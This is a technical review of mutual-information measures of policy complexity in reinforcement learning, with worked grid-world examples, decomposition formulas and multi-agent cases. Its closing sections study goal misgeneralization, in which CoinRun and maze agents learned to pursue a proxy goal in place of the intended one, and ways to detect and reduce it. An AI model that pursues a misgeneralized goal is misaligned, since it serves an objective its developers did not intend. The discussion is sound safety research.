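| Discounted Information | Average behaviour | Fixed, here uniform | Discounted | 2.44 |
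| Mutual-information regularisation | Average behaviour | The agent's discounted visits | Discounted | 2.37 |
| Decision Information | Average behaviour | Live, from all starts | Count fully | 5.75 |

Like maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, InfoRL measures divergence from a uniform default, so it assigns 2 bits to each move. Archer and colleagues object that this ignores habits. Larsson and colleagues' Discounted Information accounts for habits but averages them over a fixed distribution of states. Archer and colleagues object to weighting states uniformly because agents pass through some states, such as those near a goal, much more often than others.

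A fifth measure, Tishby and Polani's information-to-go, also includes the information that the environment processes in producing the next state. It leaves out the agent's first decision and weights the states uniformly. Every step adds to the environmental term, so minimising information-to-go favours short routes even when information is heavily penalised. Archer and colleagues removed the environmental term so that only the reward would draw the agent towards the goal.

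The paper's main numerical example is a 5×5 grid in which the agent takes shortest routes. Going from a corner to the centre requires 5.42 bits of information, while the reverse trip requires only 1.42. Both trips take four moves, two in each of two directions, so each has six shortest routes. If the goal is the centre, agents starting all over the grid use the four directions equally often. A default with those frequencies would produce 4⁴ = 256 equally likely four-move sequences, of which six are shortest routes from the corner. The agent chooses evenly among the six, so the trip requires log₂(256/6) = 5.42 bits. If the goal is the corner, agents need only two directions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 sequences and the trip requires log₂(16/6) = 1.42 bits.

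For an agent that takes shortest routes, the whole difference of 4 bits, 1 for each move, comes from including starts all over the grid in the default. An agent that always started in the corner and went to the centre would use only two directions, so its default would give each a probability of one half, and its route would also take 1.42 bits. Archer and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the precision needed to stop in the centre, since a wall keeps the agent from overshooting a corner. Walls do help the agents in their experiments that can use only a little information, but an agent that takes shortest routes never bumps into a wall.

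How they average over episodes also affects their figures. With the goal one square diagonally from the centre, a single move into it carries 3.22 bits from the square below and 1.35 bits from the square above. These values imply that agents go up in 10.7% of decisions and down in 39.2%, which are the shares obtained by computing each episode's shares and then averaging them. Pooling all the decisions would instead give 3.81 and 1.22 bits.

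Totals like these are easy to confuse with averages. *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* reports relevant information, an average per decision, of 1.28 bits for a goal in the centre of a grid and 0.25 bits for one in a corner. The 1.28 bits should be compared with 5.42/4 = 1.35 bits, but only roughly, because an average over one route weights the states differently from an average over many routes.

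### Training with an information penalty

A penalty on I(S;A) is difficult to optimise because the policy affects which states the agent visits. Suppose a door above cell 1 leads to a second passage, where the agent goes up at every step until it reaches the goal. If the agent goes right in cell 1, I(S;A) is 0.544 bits. If it goes up instead, I(S;A) is zero, although its policy in every other cell is the same. Changing that one action changes which states the agent visits later, the marginal m and the penalty for each action.

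*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) analyses this problem using an objective that subtracts (1/β) log[π(a|s)/q(a)] from the reward at each step. The best q for a given policy is the policy's action distribution averaged over the states it visits, so q changes whenever the policy does. Standard planning methods improve the action in each state separately, which doesn't work if the policy in each state affects the penalty in all the others.

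Following a suggestion by Tishby and Polani, Leibfried and Grau-Moya compute the default from a distribution p(s) that doesn't depend on the policy. They then alternate between two steps:

q(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a|s)

π(a|s) ∝ q(a) exp{β[R(s,a) + γ E V(s′)]}

R(s,a) is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. They prove that, for fixed values V, the error falls in proportion to 1/M after M rounds. They have no proof that the procedure still converges when V is updated too, but it converged in a grid world.

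However, the penalty then no longer equals the mutual information over the states the agent visits. By the identity for a fixed q, it is higher by D(m‖q). In the corridor with the side passage, uniform weights make q half left, 7/16 right and 1/16 up, even though the agent never enters the passage where it would go left. Each action on the agent's route therefore has half the default probability it would have if q matched the visits, so the penalty is 1.544 bits per decision instead of 0.544. Leibfried and Grau-Moya leave it to future work to make p(s) consistent with how the agent can move between states.

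MIRACLE, their deep-learning algorithm for controlling simulated robots, doesn't use a fixed distribution. Many combinations of joint angles and speeds can't occur, so there is no sensible p(s) to write down in advance. MIRACLE instead takes states from the replay buffer and trains a network, which serves as q, to reproduce the distribution of the stored actions. Some of those actions come from old policies, so the current policy's average log-ratio can exceed its mutual information. With the corridor buffer described earlier and a network that learned this distribution perfectly, the average log-ratio would be 1.37 bits, while the mutual information over the same states is 0.337 bits.

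That buffer is an extreme case. In tests with ten runs per task, MIRACLE consistently earned more reward on the simpler robots than an otherwise identical algorithm with a uniform default. It sometimes earned more on the more complex robots too, with a clear gain on a four-legged robot. Leibfried and Grau-Moya suggest that MIRACLE may not help when the best actions differ from those the agent has taken before.

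### MI-SARSA: design

MI-SARSA, the algorithm of Wu and Sims, lets the default follow the agent's behaviour. It builds on SARSA, a standard method that learns the value Q(s,a) of each action from the reward it brings and the value of the next action the agent takes. The default p(a) starts out uniform. After each action aₜ, the algorithm updates it:

p(a) ← (1 − λ) p(a) + λ·1[a = aₜ]

The last term adds λ to the default probability of the action just taken, so the weight of older actions decays faster when λ is larger. The algorithm then subtracts β[log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log p(aₜ)] from the reward and updates Q. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp[Q(s,a)/τ], where the temperature τ controls how random its choices are.

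The temperature adds randomness beyond what the information penalty calls for. Once the values have settled, substituting the penalised reward into the choice rule gives

π(a|s) ∝ p(a)^(β/(β+τ)) exp[G(s,a)/(β+τ)]

where G(s,a) is the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The best policy for the information penalty alone would be proportional to p(a) exp[G(s,a)/β]. MI-SARSA comes close to this form only if τ is much smaller than β. It therefore doesn't necessarily find the highest reward possible at a given complexity, particularly when the penalty is weak.

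### MI-SARSA: reward-complexity curves

Wu and Sims trained agents with values of β from 0 to 5 in two small worlds. One was an 8×8 frozen lake, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a hole and −1 for each step. The other was a 4×12 grid along a cliff, with −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran for another 100 under the learned policy. They plotted each agent's average return (the total reward per episode) against its complexity (the average log-ratio over the state-action pairs it visited), and repeated this with 50 random seeds.

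In both worlds, higher-complexity agents earned more reward. According to the text, low-complexity agents varied more between seeds, but according to the caption for the cliff world, variation was greater at high complexity.

Each curve combines a total per episode with an average per decision. An agent that wanders for 50 steps at 0.2 bits per decision uses 10 bits per episode. One that walks straight to the goal in 14 steps at 0.6 bits per decision uses 8.4 bits. The first agent would look simpler on these plots, although it uses more information per episode.

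### Why the running average can differ from I(S;A)

If Wu and Sims froze p when testing began, their figure exceeds I(S;A) by D(m‖p). The size of this excess depends on λ, and the paper doesn't give a value for λ. A very small λ keeps actions from early in training in the average, while a large one lets the last few actions dominate.

The last action of an episode isn't a random sample of behaviour. In the corridor, it is always "up". If training stops at the end of an episode and λ = 0.1, the frozen default gives "up" a probability of 0.176 instead of 0.125, and the reported complexity is 0.557 bits, slightly above 0.544. If λ = 0.5, it rises to 1.004 bits.

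If p keeps changing, the average can also be too low. MI-SARSA updates the default before it computes the penalty, so the penalty uses a default probability that has already been raised for the action just taken. In the corridor with λ = 0.1, this reduces the average to 0.472 bits, below the true mutual information. Updating the default after computing the penalty would give 0.624 bits. The upper bound doesn't apply when the update comes first, because the default then already includes the action it is meant to predict.

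A simple remedy is to discard the running average after training and compute m from the finished policy's own visits, leaving out terminal states.

The default also matters for Wu and Sims's prediction that reaction time rises with the divergence in a state. In cell 8 of the corridor, the divergence is 3 bits if the agent always starts in cell 1 but 2.17 bits if it can start in any cell, because the agent then goes up more often overall. The model therefore predicts a faster response in cell 8 when the agent can start anywhere, even though its policy is the same. An experiment with human participants could test this directly.

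### Different states along one curve

Even with an exact m, each point on a reward-complexity curve is an average over the states that one agent visited. In the frozen lake, an agent under a strong penalty relies less on its location and may fall into a hole early or wander, while an agent under a weak penalty spends more time on a good route. Moving along the curve therefore changes both how the agents respond to states and which states are included in the average.

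For example, suppose a penalty makes the corridor agent go up only half the time in cell 8. Otherwise it walks right, into the wall, and has to choose again. It now makes two decisions in cell 8 on average, so two in nine of its decisions happen there instead of one in eight. The new policy's mutual information is 0.281 bits over its own visits, but only 0.212 bits over the original agent's visits. A curve based on each agent's own visits would therefore drop from 0.544 to 0.281 bits, while one based on the original agent's visits would drop to 0.212. The first drop is smaller because the penalised agent spends more time in the one cell where it acts differently.

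## Comparing figures when the visited states differ

Two values of I(S;A) can differ because the policies differ, because the agents visited different states, or for both reasons, as with the penalised corridor agent. If only the visited states change, an exact formula gives the effect. If the policy changes too, separating the two effects requires the saved policies and a small table.

### The effect of new frequencies on a fixed policy

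Suppose the occupancy distribution changes from p to p′ while π stays the same. The marginal action distribution then changes from m to m′. The identity for a fixed action distribution, with m in the place of q and the states weighted by p′, gives

Σₛ p′(s) D(π(·|s)‖m) = I′ + D(m′‖m)

where I′ is the new mutual information. Subtracting the old value, I = Σₛ p(s) D(π(·|s)‖m), and rearranging gives

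I′ − I = Σₛ [p′(s) − p(s)] D(π(·|s)‖m) − D(m′‖m)

The sum measures the effect of reweighting the states. It is positive if visits shift towards states where the agent's behaviour was furthest from its old average. The divergence D(m′‖m) measures the effect of the change in that average, and it can only lower the result. The average moves towards what the agent does in the states that have become more common, so the agent's behaviour in those states stands out less.

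| Policy and change in frequencies | Old value, bits | Reweighting | Marginal | New value, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state policy, from 50/50 to 90/10 | 0.397 | +0.020 | −0.254 | 0.163 |
| Two-state policy, from 50/50 to 10/90 | 0.397 | −0.020 | −0.232 | 0.145 |
| Corridor, cell 8 from 1/8 to 2/9 of decisions | 0.544 | +0.273 | −0.052 | 0.764 |

The two-state policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. When state 1 accounts for 90% of decisions, the agent takes action 1 83% of the time instead of 55%. Its behaviour in state 1 is now close to its average, and the divergence there falls from 0.422 to 0.029 bits. In state 2 the divergence rises from 0.372 to 1.377 bits, but only a tenth of the decisions happen there. In the corridor, the reweighting effect is larger than the marginal one, because the extra visits go to the one cell where the agent does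 something unusual. (The last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

If a paper lists the divergence in each state, a reader can weight those divergences by new state frequencies to get an upper bound on the new mutual information. The bound can be loose, as in the 90/10 split, where it is 0.417 bits and the true value is 0.163 bits. The bound is much tighter when the frequencies change little. Going from 50/50 to 51/49 adds 0.0005 bits through reweighting and removes 0.0001 bits through the marginal. If the new states lead to an action the agent never took before, both effects are infinite, and the analyst has to compute I and I′ separately.

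The formula doesn't apply if S is a cell of merged states whose policy π(a|c) itself changes with the visits.

Dividing by the action entropy H(A) doesn't remove the dependence on the visited states. For the two-state policy, the ratio falls from 0.400 to 0.248 when the split of visits changes from 50/50 to 90/10. Sociologists have the same problem when they measure segregation by the mutual information between, say, occupation and gender, which is a standard index. Elbers (2021), in *A Method for Studying Differences in Segregation Across Time and Space*, points out that the normalised index depends on both the sizes of the occupations and the overall share of women, although some researchers believed it was insensitive to changes in the population. For a deterministic policy, the ratio is 1 whichever states are visited, as long as the agent takes more than one action, so it doesn't distinguish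 a simple policy from a varied one.

### Pooling data from several environments

Suppose an agent uses the same policy in two environments. A share α of the pooled decisions comes from the first, which has occupancy distribution p₁ and action frequencies m₁. The rest come from the second, with p₂ and m₂. The pooled action frequencies are m = αm₁ + (1 − α)m₂. Applying the fixed-distribution identity to each environment, with m in the place of q, gives

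I(pooled) = αI₁ + (1 − α)I₂ + αD(m₁‖m) + (1 − α)D(m₂‖m)

The divergences are never negative, so the pooled mutual information is at least the weighted average of the separate values. It is strictly higher whenever the agent's action frequencies differ between the environments. Mutual information is therefore concave in p for a fixed policy. *Capacity Analysis for Continuous Alphabet Channels with Side Information, Part I* proves this for continuous variables in the same way, by measuring every divergence against one auxiliary distribution.

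If the two-state agent works in one environment with a 90/10 split and another with a 10/90 split, the separate values are 0.163 and 0.145 bits. Pooling equal amounts of data gives 0.397 bits, which is 0.243 bits above the average of the separate values. This excess is the information that the environment's name gives about the action. It can't exceed the entropy of the environment label, which is 1 bit for two equally common environments. An agent that always goes left in one building and always goes right in another has zero bits in each and 1 bit in the pooled data. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, so a report that pools environments should also give the separate values.

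Pooling different policies over the same states has the opposite effect. *On the Information Loss of the Max-Log Approximation in BICM Systems* (2014), a paper on digital communication, notes that mutual information is convex in the channel when the input distribution is fixed. The pooled value therefore can't exceed the average of the separate values. Suppose one person presses the left key for a circle and the right key for a square, and another person does the reverse. If both see the two shapes equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit for each person and 0 bits for their pooled data.

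Lai and Gershman avoid this by computing a separate value for each person in each condition. But a person's policy changes as they learn during a block of trials, so a single value for the block can be lower than the average over its stages. Lai and Gershman also plot complexity over a sliding window of 30 trials, which reduces the mixing of early and late policies but leaves fewer trials for each estimate.

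When both the policy and the visited states differ, pooling the data can raise or lower the mutual information. In the replay buffer described earlier, pooling raised it above the value for either policy. Data from a whole training run have the same problem. In one experiment, Wu and Sims trained each agent on a sequence of 20 maps, with 100 episodes per map. A complexity value pooled over such a sequence would combine changes in the hazards, the route and the policy.

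### Rankings can reverse

State visits can change which of two policies has the higher mutual information, because they affect each policy differently. Suppose there are four states. Policy 1 goes left only in state 1, policy 2 goes left only in state 4, and both go right everywhere else. Both are deterministic, so each policy's mutual information equals its action entropy.

| Frequencies of states 1 to 4 | Policy 1, bits | Policy 2, bits |
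|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.971 | 0.469 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.469 | 0.971 |

Each policy makes one exception, and the policy whose exception comes up more often has the higher mutual information, although neither is more complex in any general sense.

Some pairs of policies have the same order under every state distribution. *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (Gomes and Figueiredo, 2023) reviews several ways to rank communication channels. In one of these, from Körner and Marton, a channel is more capable than another if it has at least as much mutual information under every input distribution. This is hard to check directly, but a stricter condition called degradation is often easier to recognise. A policy is a degraded version of another if you could reproduce it by randomly altering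 the other policy's actions without looking at the state. For example, an agent that follows policy 1 but replaces its action with a random one 10% of the time can't have more mutual information than policy 1 on any shared distribution.

The guarantee doesn't cover agents that visit the states at different frequencies. Suppose one agent always goes left in one state and right in another, while a second does the same but takes the opposite action 10% of the time. If the first agent makes 99% of its decisions in one state, its state-action mutual information is 0.081 bits. If the second divides its decisions equally between the two states, it has 0.531 bits, although its policy is a degraded version of the first agent's.

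Comparing the highest mutual information that two policies can reach doesn't settle their order either. Gomes and Figueiredo note that a channel can have a higher maximum without being more capable, although a more capable channel always has at least as high a maximum. Policies 1 and 2 can both reach 1 bit, but each has higher mutual information than the other under some state distributions.

When the order of two policies can reverse, it helps to know by how much. *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (2024) defines one channel as more capable than another "with advantage η" if, under every input distribution, its mutual information plus η is at least as large as the other's. For policy 1 compared with policy 2, η is 1 bit. If the agents divide their decisions equally between states 2 and 4, policy 1 has zero bits of mutual information and policy 2 has 1 bit.

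For other pairs, η is small enough to ignore. The two-state policy has a mirror image that takes action 1 with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. The two policies have equal mutual information when the states are equally common. Otherwise, which policy has more depends on which state is more common, but the difference never exceeds about 0.022 bits. A published difference of 0.2 bits between them could therefore only come from the policies visiting the states at different rates or from an error.

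### People who see some stimuli more often

In Task 1 of their key-pressing study, Lai and Gershman varied how often the three images appeared between two conditions. Every image had one best key, and the other two keys were equally unlikely to bring a reward. The rewards were the same in both conditions. In the first, each image appeared 30 times. In the second, one image appeared 90 times and the others 30 times each, so the frequencies were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

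A person who always pressed the best key would have a policy complexity of 1.585 bits in the first condition and 1.371 in the second, where the same policy would use one key more than the others. But Lai and Gershman found no significant difference in complexity (t(199) = −0.829, p = 0.408), while the average reward was higher with unequal frequencies. Measured complexity rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which, with 200 people, is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.08 to a rise of about 0.20.

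The result doesn't contradict the calculation, which assumes that the policy stays the same. People could act differently in the two conditions, and the other measurements suggest that they did. When the frequencies were unequal, their choices were less random and they responded faster.

A small improvement in accuracy would be enough to hide the effect of the image frequencies. Suppose a person presses the best key 80% of the time for every image and each of the other keys 10% of the time. This policy's mutual information is 0.663 bits when the images are equally common and 0.557 bits when they are not. If the person's accuracy rose to 84% in the second condition, the mutual information would return to about 0.66 bits. Reward would rise and randomness would fall, as they did in the experiment.

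Lai and Gershman's theory also predicts a change in policy, because the bias towards frequently used keys should now favour the best key for the frequent image. When people pressed a wrong key for one of the rarer images, they chose the best key for the frequent image more often than the other wrong key. The effects were small (0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two images), but people showed no such preference when the images were equally common.

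Practice could explain some of the other differences. The second condition had 150 trials rather than 90, and the same image appeared in 90 of the 150, so people had more time to learn the response they needed most often. This could have raised the average reward and made choices less random even without a capacity limit. Practice is a less natural explanation for the preference among wrong keys, since that preference brought no extra reward.

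### When other agents produce the signal

An agent's state distribution can change because other agents in its group behave differently. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) studied a repeated public goods game, in which every agent chooses whether to cooperate for the benefit of the group. Each agent observes only how many agents cooperated in the previous round.

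One group contained two learning programs and three players with fixed rules. Two of the fixed players always cooperated or always defected, and the third, majority tit-for-tat, chose its action based on the number of cooperators. Papadopoulos and Psannis ran the game with 100 random seeds and analysed the last 4,000 of 12,000 rounds. Separately, they tested small recurrent networks produced by simulated evolution, over 5,000 rounds.

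| Agent | Mean I(observation; action), bits | Range over seeds or upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates or always defects | 0 | 0 in every run |
| Majority tit-for-tat | 0.880 | 0.004 to 1.000 |
| Two learning programs | 0.623 and 0.622 | 0.000 to 0.918 |
| Evolved networks | near zero | mean action entropy of 0.030 |

Majority tit-for-tat shows this most clearly because its rule is the same in every run. The rule is deterministic, so a value of 1.000 bits means the agent cooperated in half the rounds, and a value of 0.004 bits means it made the same choice in all but about one of the 4,000 rounds. The values differ only because the group behaved differently, and a single run could have given almost any value from 0 to 1 bit.

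For the learning programs, both the policy and the signal vary between runs. The value was above 0.6 bits in 66 of the 100 runs and below 0.3 in 16. Papadopoulos and Psannis correctly conclude that a value from one run describes that run, not the learning algorithm. They also say that in the 16 low runs the program settled on a policy nearly independent of the signal, but the values alone don't support this. A program that responds strongly to the number of cooperators would also have a low value if that number rarely changed, as happened with tit-for-tat in its lowest run.

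The learning programs also appear to have kept changing during the analysed rounds. One program's average action entropy was 0.866 bits, so about 0.24 bits of uncertainty remained once the signal was known. The programs chose at random in 2% of rounds. If they otherwise followed a fixed rule, this would account for only about 0.08 bits with two actions. Some of the rest probably comes from pooling earlier and later policies.

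The evolved networks cooperated in only 0.3% of rounds, so their action entropy capped their mutual information at 0.030 bits on average, however they processed the signal. Their low mutual information shows that they nearly always defected when playing with other evolved networks. It doesn't show how they would respond to a more varied signal, so it can't be compared fairly with that of the learning programs, which played in a different group.

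### A table of policies and distributions

To separate the effects, an analyst can evaluate every policy on every agent's states:

1. Save each policy, including its settings for randomness.
2. Run each policy for whole episodes and save the states in which it makes a decision.
3. For each pair of a policy and a set of states, compute the policy's action probabilities in those states. Average them to obtain a new m, and then compute I(S;A).
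4. Put the results in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each set of states.

Step 3 requires a new m for every cell of the table, because reusing the old one would omit the marginal effect and make the result too high. Computing the new m requires no new episodes, only the policy's action probabilities for states already recorded. In Wu and Sims's frozen lake, a policy consists of four action probabilities for each of 64 squares.

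The table for the corridor compares the original agent with the penalised one, which goes up only half the time in cell 8. The last column weights the two sets of visits equally.

| | Original agent's visits | Penalised agent's visits | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.544 | 0.764 | 0.666 |
| Penalised policy | 0.212 | 0.281 | 0.252 |

Differences within a column come only from the policies, and those within a row only from the visits. Measuring each agent on its own visits, as Wu and Sims do, gives the top-left value and the middle value of the bottom row, a drop of 0.263 bits. The drop within a single column is larger, at 0.331 bits on the original agent's visits and 0.483 bits on the penalised agent's.

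He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, used shared states to check a different property of simulated robots, the share of motor commands close to the limits of the allowed range. They had trained policies with three versions of a reward for randomness, which led to different average commands. The policies might have differed only because the robots ended up in different positions, so He and colleagues scored every policy on the same saved states. The three versions still ranked in the same order.

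For people and animals, the analyst has to estimate the policy from choices. Task 1 suits this because every image appears at least 30 times in both conditions. For each condition, the analyst could estimate the probability that a person presses each key when shown each image, then weight those estimates first by one condition's image frequencies and then by the other's. One person's estimates would be rough because some images have only 30 trials, but the average over 200 people could show whether a change in policy offset the change in frequencies.

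In the public goods game, the analyst could evaluate all the learned policies on one shared distribution of the signal, such as the mixture over all 100 runs. Tit-for-tat would serve as a check on the method, since its mutual information should then be the same in every run. Any remaining spread among the learning programs would come from differences in their policies. The comparison wouldn't predict what would happen if a program joined a different group, because the other players would react to it and change the signal again.

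Evaluating a policy on another agent's states can also involve states that did not occur in the policy's training, where its action probabilities may be arbitrary.

### When the two effects interact

In the corridor, the effect of the policy depends on whose visits the analyst uses, and the effect of the visits depends on the policy. The new visits add 0.221 bits to the original policy but only 0.069 to the penalised one. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

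I(new policy, new visits) − I(new policy, old visits) − I(old policy, new visits) + I(old policy, old visits)

This is −0.152 bits for the corridor, more than half the size of the reported drop, so there is no single correct way to divide the drop between policy and visits. Changing the policy first attributes −0.331 bits to the policy and +0.069 bits to the visits, while changing the visits first attributes −0.483 bits to the policy and +0.221 bits to the visits.

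Elbers averages the results from the two orders, a method known as the Shapley decomposition. In an invented labour market, segregation rises by 0.123 nats. Changes in the pattern of segregation account for 0.035 or 0.026 of this, depending on the order, and Elbers reports the average, 0.031. For the corridor, the same method gives −0.407 bits for the policy and +0.145 for the visits. These add up to the total, but neither is an effect that could be observed by holding one agent's states or one agent's policy fixed. The average is a reasonable summary when the two orders give nearly the same result, as in the labour market.

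He et al. report a more extreme case, in which a program controlling 80 simulated muscles sent 89.1% of its commands close to a limit. Removing the randomness left 83.8%, while keeping the randomness but centring the average command left 77.5%. With both changes, no commands would be close to a limit. Randomness therefore adds 5 percentage points if the average commands stay as they are, and 78 if they are centred. The mean of the two, about 41 points, would describe neither situation. He et al. give all four values instead of a single split between the two causes, and reporting all four is also advisable for mutual information when the interaction is large.

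Other parts of Elbers's method don't carry over to policies. Mutual information is symmetric, so a sociologist can hold fixed either the gender mix within each occupation or the distribution of each gender across occupations. In one of Elbers's examples, only the sizes of the occupations change, yet one calculation gives no change in the underlying pattern and the other gives a fall of 0.021 nats. Elbers therefore holds the odds ratios fixed, which treats both variables alike.

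States and actions have different roles for an agent. It keeps the same policy when it visits different states, and the policy and the visited states together determine how often it takes each action. The natural quantity to hold fixed is therefore π(a|s). If an agent's odds of taking action 1 doubled in every state, Elbers's method would show only a change in the marginals, although the policy had changed in every state.

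If the analyst needs one number, the choice of column should depend on the research question. An analyst would use the original agent's visits to find out whether a penalty simplified what an agent does in situations the original agent faced, and the penalised agent's visits to compare that agent's actions with what the original policy would have done in its place. For a reward-complexity curve with 50 policies, the full table would have 2,500 cells, so one column is more practical. An equal mixture of all the agents' visits is a reasonable choice, provided that the analyst fixes it before looking at the results and also plots the values over each agent's own visits.

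## What a figure from training says about unvisited states

A state that the agent never visits has zero weight in I(S;A), so the policy's action probabilities there don't affect the result. Suppose an agent goes right in one state and left in another, and only the first state occurs during training. The mutual information is zero in training, but it is 1 bit after deployment if the two states are then equally common, even though the policy's parameters are the same. An agent that goes right in both states also has zero mutual information in training, and it stays at zero after deployment.

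Rarely visited states have almost as little effect as unvisited ones. If an agent takes one action in 99.9% of its decisions and a different one in a single state that accounts for the other 0.1%, I(S;A) is 0.0114 bits. This is the most that a single state that rare can add, because its contribution cannot exceed the entropy of the split between it and all the others. An analyst could easily overlook such a state, since a log of 500 decisions has a 61% chance of not including it. Sampling error can also produce a value of this size. An agent that picks between two actions at random in 64 states would appear to have about 0.0114 bits after 4,000 decisions.

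The rare action could be braking when an alarm sounds or switching the alarm off, and the mutual information would be the same.

### CoinRun: a coin that was always next to the wall

CoinRun is a video game for testing reinforcement-learning programs. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

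The agents had to jump over obstacles, so their actions must have depended on the screen, and I(S;A) with the whole screen as the state would have been well above zero. But the coin's position relative to the wall was the same in every training level, and a constant has zero mutual information with the action under any policy. The conditional mutual information is also zero, as with the shapes and colours that always matched.

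In a simplified game, the agent makes one decision per level. It stands in the middle, the end wall is always on the right, and the coin is on either the left or the right. The state is the side the coin is on.

| How often the coin is on the left | Agent that follows the coin, bits | Agent that always goes right, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of levels | 0.081 | 0 |
| 50% of levels | 1 | 0 |

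If the coin is never on the left, both agents take the same actions and earn the same reward, so the training data can't show which of the two policies an agent has learned. The 1% row corresponds to training with the coin's side random in 2% of levels. In the real game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. So a small change in the training levels, which changes the mutual information by less than a tenth of a bit in the stripped-down game, can accompany a large change in what agents do when the coin moves.

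*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about this ambiguity. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training distribution but very different ones somewhere else. If a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The result shows only that this is possible, because the proof assumes nothing about which policies real training methods favour.

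### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when a few training levels do distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the substitute goal loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most α, where α is the fraction of levels that distinguish the goals. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average reward can end with this policy if α is no larger than ε.

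The experiments used a simulated mouse in a maze. With levels drawn at random, the mouse learned to go to the corner where the cheese usually was, rather than to the cheese, unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% when the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese. Another method trains more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the corner task, all versions of this method worked when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The most flexible version, with exact knowledge of the best possible reward, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the program had to estimate the best possible reward from past attempts, the same version did worse than training on random levels in the game with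 keys and chests.

An agent can generalize without training on every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else. But in a maze, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training on more of the states an agent can reach makes it less likely to exploit correlations that hold only in training.

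### Interventions that separate the explanations

To find out whether an action depends on the coin or on something correlated with it, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other. Moving the coin away from the wall does this, but the number of coins collected is a poor measure of the result, because an agent running to the right will hit some by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins. A program that used no input from the screen and only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

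It is better to compare what the agent does in matched situations. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether an agent intends an outcome by checking if it would change its behaviour were that outcome already guaranteed. If an agent is certain to get the coin and still runs to the end of the level, it wasn't running there to get the coin. The paper applies this test to CoinRun agents trained with varied coin positions. They stop heading for the end when the coin is directly in front of them, so they did intend to get it. The test assumes that the experimenter and the agent share a causal model of the game, and that the experimenter can make the necessary changes.

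Moving the coin does not show whether the agent is heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so it was heading right. The agent's estimates of future reward, however, were highest next to the wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no clear difference to them.

A different agent playing the game would also reach unfamiliar states, but several features may change at once. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore recommends changing the simulator directly, by adding or removing an object or altering one of its properties.

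These tests require access to the agent, but an analyst may have only a record of its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on what can be predicted from such a record when the agent chooses actions using an internal model of the world. In the paper's example, a medical program has exact figures for how well two treatments work in its training population. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure has been fixed by another drug. Different internal models fit all the data, and the program's estimate of the first treatment's advantage over the second could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't rule out either choice. Data from experiments that change parts of the environment can narrow the range.

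### From low information to a simple goal

Low mutual information in training doesn't show that an agent's policy is simple in unvisited states, or that its goal is simple. Wu and Sims write that low mutual information corresponds to simple behaviour that is insensitive to the state, which is correct for the states included in the average. Since I(S;A) is the average divergence from m, the agent makes at most a fraction I(S;A)/t of its decisions in states where the divergence is t bits or more. If I(S;A) is 0.01 bits, at most 1% of decisions can come from states where the divergence is 1 bit or more.

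A low value also places a limit on what happens after a moderate distribution shift. Suppose no state becomes more than r times as common as it was in training. The training divergences, weighted by the new state frequencies, give an upper bound on the new mutual information I′, and this weighted average is at most r times the old value I:

I′ ≤ r I

If the exceptional state from the start of this section rises from 0.1% to 1% of decisions, the bound is 0.114 bits and the actual value is 0.081 bits. But if a state appears that never occurred in training, r is infinite and there is no bound.

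The argument therefore fails when it moves from visited states to the whole policy. With 20 unvisited states and four actions, there are about 1.1 trillion deterministic ways to complete the policy, some following a short rule and others arbitrary, and all have the same mutual information in training.

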